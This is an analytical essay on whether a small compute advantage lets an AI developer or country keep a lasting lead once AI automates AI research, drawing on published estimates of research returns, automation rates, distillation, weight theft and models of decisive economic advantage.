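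Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the analysis. When they counted all research compute equally, the elasticity was 2.58, so an explosion would be possible. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0. Experiments of that size had become more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute had become cheaper.

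The data are too limited to show which version is right. There were only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, which makes it hard to estimate how companies respond when that number changes.

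If progress does depend on experiments near the size of the largest models, the value of a compute lead depends on how the leader uses it. A leader with twice the compute can run twice as many of these experiments if its models are the same size as its rival's. If it instead uses twice as much compute to train each model, it can run only as many as its rival.

Davidson argues that compute probably won't stop an explosion early on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), his research note on the subject, starts with a formula that economists use for labor and capital. If both inputs have equal weight and compute stays fixed, even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most

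maximum speed-up = 2^(−1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that is closer to 0 when labor can more easily replace compute. A study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4, which limits the speed-up to about 6. With a ρ of −0.2 the limit is 32, and with −0.15 it is about 100.

In this formula, top speed is proportional to compute. If both sides reached their limits, the benefit of a compute lead would therefore be proportional to its size, as in Heim's comparison of AI systems to remote employees.

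Davidson considers a limit of 6 implausibly low for AI. Unlimited researchers could choose better experiments, run smaller ones, and stop them as soon as the result was clear. A washing machine factory has few similar options. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can grow even when compute doesn't. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer experiments near the size of the largest ones, yet algorithms kept improving.

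That last argument is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about a world with fixed compute, because many of the improvements from those years may have worked only because models were getting larger.

Davidson expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0. Limited compute would then have little effect on the early stages but could stop the process after software had improved by several factors of ten. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone could produce the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

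### How close AI research is to the threshold

AI already does much of the routine work at leading developers. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

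The second figure is more informative, because writing code is only part of research. It also allows a rough check on Tadepalli's model. In that model, the work AI can't do shrinks by about 65% in five months. At Anthropic, the share of work that still needed closer human involvement fell from 99% to 74%, a decline of about 25%. With Anthropic's rate in Tadepalli's formula, the capability returns fall from 3.45 to about 1. Companies may take a while to hand over work AI can already do, and five months at one company is very little data. Still, capability may be closer to the dividing line than his estimate suggests.

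AI is also getting better at deciding what to investigate, which skeptics often describe as a human strength. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic of how well Claude models and human researchers make AI research decisions. Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

Better decisions could ease the compute bottleneck. Suppose a developer's AI chose experiments so well that it needed half as much compute as human researchers to learn the same amount. The developer could then keep up with a rival that had twice the compute for experiments but relied on people. It would gain no advantage over a rival with an equally good model. The 64% figure doesn't show how much compute better decisions save, or whether the same skill would help with frontier-scale experiments.

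Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is from how much a better model raises research productivity. They calculate that progress accelerates on its own if a one-point improvement in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and the higher-scoring Claude Opus 4.8.

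The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable benefit. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains by a factor of 1.4 to 2, which would be 2 to 4% per point.

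The 15% requirement is based on an *r* of 1. If *r* were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the requirement would be about 8%, and the gains that Anthropic's staff reported would already be enough. The conclusion that AI hasn't reached the threshold therefore depends partly on *r*, the least certain number in the debate.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and universities, also judge that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. They note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

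### Whether the crossing would be abrupt

Passing *r* = 1 would not by itself cause a sudden change. The table below uses the formula for doubling times and assumes that the first doubling of software takes a month.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 9.9 months | 54 months |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 5.9 months | 14.5 months |
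| 1 | The same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 4.4 months | 7.7 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

A developer with an *r* of 0.9 and one with an *r* of 1.1 would look much the same for several months, although progress would eventually slow for the first and accelerate for the second. The change could be even more gradual. Forethought's simulations account for duplicated work and for the limited value of extra researchers when compute is fixed. With their median settings and an *r* of 1.2, each doubling is at first only about 3% shorter than the last.

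Automating the last few tasks could have a more sudden effect. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only people can do limit how much research a developer can carry out, even with unlimited compute:

maximum research output = 1 / (1 − automated share)^(1/(1 − σ))

Output is 1 when people do every task. The table compares his value for σ with the strictest case, in which no task can make up for another.

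| Share of tasks automated | Maximum output, σ = 0.61 | Maximum output, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 5.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 62 | 5 |
| 90% | 370 | 10 |

Going from 80% to 90% automation raises the maximum far more than going from nothing to 26%. These are upper limits, and a developer with a fixed amount of compute might fall far short of them. But they show how automation could rise steadily for years with modest effects and then make a large difference within months.

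The gap between two developers would depend on how quickly automation advances. A margin of 2 equals about two or three months of progress, according to the estimate from METR's tasks. At Anthropic's pace between March and August 2026, that is a difference of 10 to 15 percentage points in the share of work automated. Such a difference would matter much more when automation is nearly complete than it did in 2026.

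An apparent takeoff could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of research much more than others, with the largest gains where an automatic test can check the result. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

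Long training runs also slow progress. They can take three months or more, so a developer may have to wait for its next model however fast its AI researchers work. It could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs instead of making the models larger, or keep improving an existing model with further training.

### What data would settle it

AI companies have most of the missing data but publish little of it. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. Anthropic published only the totals. The full ratings would show whether the remaining work is spread evenly or concentrated in a few tasks that AI can't do.

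Better estimates of *r* would require companies to report how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much goes to running AI researchers. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't say how large the share was.

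Measuring efficiency at several scales of compute would help explain why Tadepalli's sources disagree so much. If new methods save as much compute in small models as in large ones, progress could continue with a fixed stock of chips. If they help only in the largest models, a developer would need more chips to keep improving its models.

The best test of the compute bottleneck would be for a company to give its research teams random amounts of staff and compute. That would be expensive, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could vary the amount of AI labor instead of human labor. It could also ask research managers how much faster they would make progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the managers expected little from more researchers alone and a lot from more compute, then a lead in compute would be worth more to a developer than a lead in automation.

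## Whether the side that crosses first stays ahead

Suppose two developers have both automated their AI research and one has 20% more compute. If progress accelerates, the leader stays only a couple of months ahead, but its advantage in capability can become enormous. If progress slows, the leader is only slightly more capable. Copying and theft can shrink the gap in either case. The leader also gains little from its advantage unless it can use that advantage before the follower catches up.

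### The same loop with unequal compute

Let *S* be the level of a developer's software compared with where it started, and let *C* be its compute. Both developers start with *S* equal to 1, and neither learns from the other. Suppose software improves at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *k* × *C*^0.5 × *S*^(1 + φ)

Here *k* is a constant. The power of 0.5 means that quadrupling compute only doubles the rate of progress. The value of φ determines whether progress accelerates, because each doubling of software takes 2^(−φ) times as long as the last. If φ is 0.5, each doubling takes 29% less time, and *r* is 2. If φ is −0.5, each takes 41% longer, and *r* is about 0.67. Both are within the range of published estimates.

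When φ is positive, the solution is

*S* = (1 − *t* / *T*)^(−1/φ)

where *T* is the time at which the formula gives infinite software, or runaway growth. *T* is proportional to 1/*C*^0.5. If φ is 0.5 and the follower would reach runaway growth in 24 months, a leader with 1.2 times the compute gets there in 24/√1.2, or 21.9 months. That is about 2.1 months sooner.

| Months since the start | Leader's software | Follower's software | Ratio | Follower's lag in months |
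|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.07 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 4.9 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 31 | 16 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 130 | 36 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 21 | 580 | 64 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 21.5 | 2,900 | 92 | 31 | 1.9 |

When the leader reaches runaway growth, the follower is at about 130 times its starting level. The follower is never more than 2.1 months behind, but the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's grows without limit.

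If φ is −0.5, the ratio settles at 1.2, the same as the compute margin. But the lag keeps growing, because the follower takes 9.5% longer than the leader to reach any given level, or almost 11 years to get where the leader got in 10. A long lag therefore doesn't always mean a large gap in capability, and the gap can be huge even when the lag is short.

When φ is 0, both sides improve exponentially and the leader's growth rate is 9.5% higher. By the time the follower's software has doubled in quality ten times, the leader's is 1.9 times as good as the follower's.

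### Physical limits and training time

Software can't improve forever, so the gap can't grow forever either. The table shows what happens for three compute margins if φ is 0.5. The last column assumes that software can improve at most 1,000-fold.

| Compute margin | Leader's head start on runaway growth | Follower's level at that point | Largest gap with a 1,000-fold limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.1 months | 130 | 13-fold |
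| 2 | 7 months | 12 | 100-fold |
| 10 | 16 months | 2.1 | 480-fold |

With a margin of 1.2, the follower reaches the limit about two months after the leader. Their software is then equally good, and the leader's only remaining advantage is 20% more compute. If the limit is 100-fold, the gap never exceeds about threefold. Progress would probably slow well before the limit, making the largest gap even smaller.

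Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much training time would slow the acceleration of AI progress. Its median assumption is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, a developer can use one additional doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time. That makes six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

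That estimate assumes developers shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. If AI takes over research suddenly, while runs still last 100 days, runaway growth takes about three times as long to arrive in Forethought's simple simulation. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long. Improving existing models could reduce the delay.

If training slows both sides equally, the follower's 2.1-month lag grows to about 2.5 months in the mild case and 6 months in the severe one, which gives the leader longer to use its advantage. But a fixed training time limits how large that advantage can get. If every new model takes three months to train, a leader that is six months ahead is two generations ahead, and it can't get further ahead just by thinking faster. Its lead in capability grows only if each generation improves more than the last.

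### How followers catch up

The calculation leaves out copying. If the follower can reproduce whatever the leader had *d* months earlier, its lag can't be much longer than *d*. If copying takes seven months, it would cut the lag for a tenfold margin from 16 months to 7. It wouldn't help a follower facing a margin of 1.2, because that follower is never more than 2.1 months behind.

Past examples suggest that copying usually takes months. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. Knowing that something is possible helps followers reproduce it. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), OpenAI made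 o1's method easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph showing that the model did better when it used more compute to answer a question. A follower that understood a new method at once would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months.

Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them. The AI Futures Project says that companies lure away their competitors' top researchers and question them about technical secrets, and that leaks like these are one reason the big developers are all within about a year of one another. But staff also move toward the leaders, who can pay more. Epoch AI puts early-career salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch doubts that the exchange of people and ideas favors followers enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

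Distillation probably helps followers more than leaders. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that it narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. That judgment is tentative because the evidence comes from only a few models. One of the broader examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

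Followers can collect enough of a leading model's output to train on. Copying much of DeepSeek-R1's ability took about 4 billion tokens of its output, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But a small model's size limits how much it can learn from this data. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while distilled models scored 62% with 32 billion parameters, 49% with 7 billion, and 34% with 1.5 billion, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Developers also need to do their own trial-and-error training to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

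If distillation reduces a margin of 10 to the equivalent of 3, the leader's head start in the two-sided calculation falls from 16 months to 10. A several-fold saving is larger than a margin of 1.2 or 2, so a follower that close behind could probably match any model it was able to distill, although it couldn't get ahead this way.

Stealing a model's weights, its trained parameters, would close the gap much faster. Suppose the follower steals the leader's software at month 20 in the example with φ at 0.5, when the leader is 3.7 times ahead. Both then have the same software, and the leader reaches runaway growth less than six days before the follower. The weights wouldn't include all the leader's training methods, so the real effect would be smaller. But a stolen model that could do AI research might help the follower work out the rest.

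The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, says AI companies can't currently stop well-resourced governments from stealing their weights. It cites a RAND estimate that a highly secure data center for running their models would cost $277 million to $345 million. That is less than 1% of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. Lost speed could be a bigger obstacle than the price, since the AI Futures Project expects many researchers to quit if their employer isolates them on a military base and takes away their phones.

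Rivals don't need to steal a model that has been openly released, but companies rarely release their best model if it is also the best in the world. Open models mostly help developers who are further behind. The leader can study them too, so they don't necessarily narrow its lead. Developers also can't rely on a steady supply of open models. Epoch AI describes how Meta argued for open models in 2024 and then moved toward closed ones, while Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek-R1's success.

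### What keeps the gap open

A leading developer could prevent followers from distilling its model by keeping the model entirely to itself, which would go further than Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This would also stop rivals from using the model as a research assistant, as Anthropic says Chinese developers do with American models. But the leader would give up sales that could pay for more compute. A leader with several close competitors may find this hard to accept, because customers can go elsewhere.

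Leaks might also become rarer as AI takes over research. In the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter argues that spying would become much harder once no human researcher held the important secrets, and that a leader further into an intelligence explosion would be better at stopping cyberattacks. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But the commenter is assuming a head start of years, or "months maybe", so the argument gives little reason to think a two-month lead would be enough.

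Experiments are harder to copy than ideas. Followers have to test which published methods work at their own scale, because some methods (Epoch AI's example is the transformer) save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. More researchers would help followers only a little. The AI Futures Project estimates that even a 1,000-fold increase in research talent would speed up progress only 25-fold if compute stayed the same. By the same reasoning, China would gain little from having two to four times as many researchers.

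In the two-sided calculation, each developer gets research help only from its own AI. If both sides could use the leader's best model, the follower's main disadvantage would be running fewer copies of it. The capability gap grows only when the leader keeps its best models, which are now its best researchers, to itself.

### How long it takes to use a lead

Whether a two-month lead matters depends on what the leader wants to do with it. A short lead helps most in software. Anthropic reports that, with access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those bugs stay fixed after rivals get a similar model. An attacker who steals secrets during a short lead also keeps them after the lead ends.

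But defenders need to act quickly. IFP estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months. In the summer of 2026, it expected Chinese organizations to be able to use a model as capable as Mythos Preview by the end of the year, which would have given American defenders about four months to prepare. GLM-5.3 could build exploits sooner than that.

Military equipment takes longer. New software for existing drones might be ready in weeks, but a new type of drone needs factories, parts and trained crews. In a made-up example, both sides need two years to build a fleet and the leader starts two months earlier, so the follower has 92% of its fleet when the leader finishes. The two months would matter more if the leader's new weapon could destroy the follower's factories before they finished the fleet.

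Better AI may also change the military balance less than its developers expect. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, could produce strategic surprise only if armed forces integrated it into their capabilities. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. Their example is cyberspace, which is also where the need for new equipment is smallest.

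Industry changes even more slowly. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report on when a lead in AGI becomes permanent, collects estimates of how long comparable changes take. The table shows how much of that time a lead of 2, 7 or 24 months would cover.

| Change | Time needed | Lead of 2 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a data center | 15 to 66 months | 3 to 13% | 11 to 47% | 36% to all of it |
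| Building a chip plant | 30 to 78 months | 3 to 7% | 9 to 23% | 31 to 80% |
| Smartphone adoption, from 10% to 50% of people | 48 months | 4% | 15% | 50% |

AI might shorten these times. If it shortened them for both sides, the follower would also catch up sooner in calendar time.

Slow adoption can also keep the follower behind, even when nothing prevents it from copying the leader's technology. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* compares income per person in Britain and Mali. Britain's was roughly 5 times as high in 1800 and is roughly 25 times as high today, although the technologies of the Industrial Revolution have long been public. Slow adoption is a greater danger for countries far from the frontier than for a close second.

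### Turning a lead into economic dominance

Sytsma asks when a temporary lead becomes a decisive economic advantage, the counterpart of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Sytsma models the gaps between two blocs in technology, how widely they use AI, and computing hardware. Each gap can shrink as the trailing bloc catches up, or grow because of another gap. For example, better technology leads to wider use, and the income from wider use pays for more hardware.

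This gives three ways for a lead to grow:

- **Intelligence explosion.** Better AI speeds up AI research.
- **Development flywheel.** Wide use provides experience and data that improve the models.
- **Hardware moat.** Higher income pays for more compute, which allows better models and wider use.

The strength of the first effect is the most important assumption. If nothing else affected the technology gap, its logarithm would grow or shrink at a constant rate each year. Sytsma allows rates from −0.30, based on how quickly research loses its value, to 0.50, based on Forethought's estimates of automated research. At −0.30, a 20% lead in technology shrinks to 4% in five years. At 0.50, the leader's technology becomes about nine times its rival's over the same period. The upper rate is based on the assumption that only a quarter of the speed-up from automated research lasts after rivals have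 copied what they can.

Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that 40 to 60% of thousands of simulations ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's and still pulling away. The share depended on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly investment responded. Of these outcomes, 96% involved self-reinforcing progress at the frontier. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years through an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years through the other routes, though some intelligence explosions took only three.

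The 40 to 60% depends on the range chosen for each input, so it is not a probability. Sytsma drew each input evenly from its range, which made technology self-reinforcing in about five eighths of the draws. A different upper or lower limit would have changed the result. The model also has only two blocs, with no allies, and it assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that both sides can rely on it.

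In the model, a small initial lead can grow into a large gap when the feedback is strong. In a typical draw with an initial advantage lasting three months, the leader begins with technology only about 13% better than the follower's. The size of the eventual gap depends much more on the feedback than on those three months. The gap takes years to appear, which leaves the follower time to respond.

Forethought makes a related argument about countries. If economic growth keeps accelerating after AGI, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one and eventually produces almost all the world's output. But countries trade, so the leader has to outgrow everyone else combined. The US produces about 25% of world output, so the countries producing the other 75% could outgrow it by trading among themselves.

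The leader would therefore need more than half the world's output, alone or with allies. Forethought considers this plausible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain relative to everyone else would bring the US to about 70%. The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which Forethought considers the strongest objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, so American companies would earn the most by using their AI to build things abroad. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort and would make the leader poorer in the short term.

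A company with slightly more compute than each of its rivals can also fall behind if two of them work together. In December 2025, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had about 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI.

### Extending a lead through policy

Governments can also try to extend a lead. IFP argues that the US should do this to gain time to manage the risks of automated research. It estimates that a tenfold compute advantage currently gives the US a lead of about eight months over China. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise that advantage to well over 100-fold and add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation could add about seven more. In the best case, the lead might exceed two years.

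These figures are roughly consistent with the evidence from METR's tasks, which suggests that each tenfold increase in compute is worth 6 to 11 months of progress. Adding that to the present eight months and the seven from distillation gives 21 to 26 months. The seven months come from an American industry estimate, though, and American companies have a commercial interest in restrictions on distillation.

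IFP's argument depends on very large advantages in computing power. If a tenfold advantage gives an eight-month lead, a twofold advantage gives about two and a half months, and a 1.2-fold advantage gives less than three weeks. Production figures can also overstate the gap in the computing power each side can use. The US and its allies make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but Chinese companies can buy some American chips, smuggle others and rent more abroad. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

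### What rivals do in the meantime

SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a paper on when a country that is behind in AI has reason to attack first. If AI's benefits come gradually, the weaker country loses more from a war than from being somewhat behind. But if AI brings a sudden, decisive advantage, the weaker country may have to choose between attacking soon and accepting permanent inferiority.

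*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended a more aggressive response if they thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, advises the US to use an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

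Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is more skeptical, arguing that existing political and military realities would limit what smarter or faster decisions could achieve. Policymakers who agreed would have little reason to start a war over AGI. CNAS likewise says that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might sometimes fail.

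In Sytsma's simulations, responding early seems to matter more than responding forcefully. In one set, once the leader's income reached five times the follower's, the follower slowed the leader's research and restricted its ability to expand. This prevented more than 90% of the decisive outcomes that came from the hardware moat or the flywheel, but only 12% of those from an intelligence explosion.

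The follower might not notice in time. In the two-sided calculation with a margin of 1.2, the leader's software is only 20% better after a year. It is twice as good by about month 18, which leaves less than four months until runaway growth. If the leader also keeps its best models secret, a follower that waits for clear evidence may find out too late. Acting on weak evidence, however, could start a conflict over a lead that would have disappeared on its own.

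### When a small margin is enough

A small compute lead produces a lasting gap only if progress accelerates, software still has a long way to improve after AI takes over the research, and the follower can't make up the difference in compute. If the leader has 1.2 times as much compute, the follower needs only 20% more to match it, which it might rent or get from a partner.

The leader must also prevent copying and theft for the whole lag, which is about 2 months for a margin of 1.2 and 7 months for a margin of 2. In that time it must gain a lasting advantage, such as far more compute, control over important systems, or the ability to stop its rival's progress.

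That last condition is the hardest to meet with a lead of two months. Even the fastest data center construction takes about 15 months, so the leader would have to rely on what it could do with software, such as a cyberattack or a profitable invention. Neither would necessarily hold a rival back for long. A company with 1.2 times its competitor's compute is therefore unlikely to stay far ahead because of that advantage alone.

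A country with a tenfold margin is in a much stronger position. In the same calculation, it would have 16 months, just enough to build more data centers before its rival reached runaway growth. But it would still have to prevent theft and limit distillation throughout.
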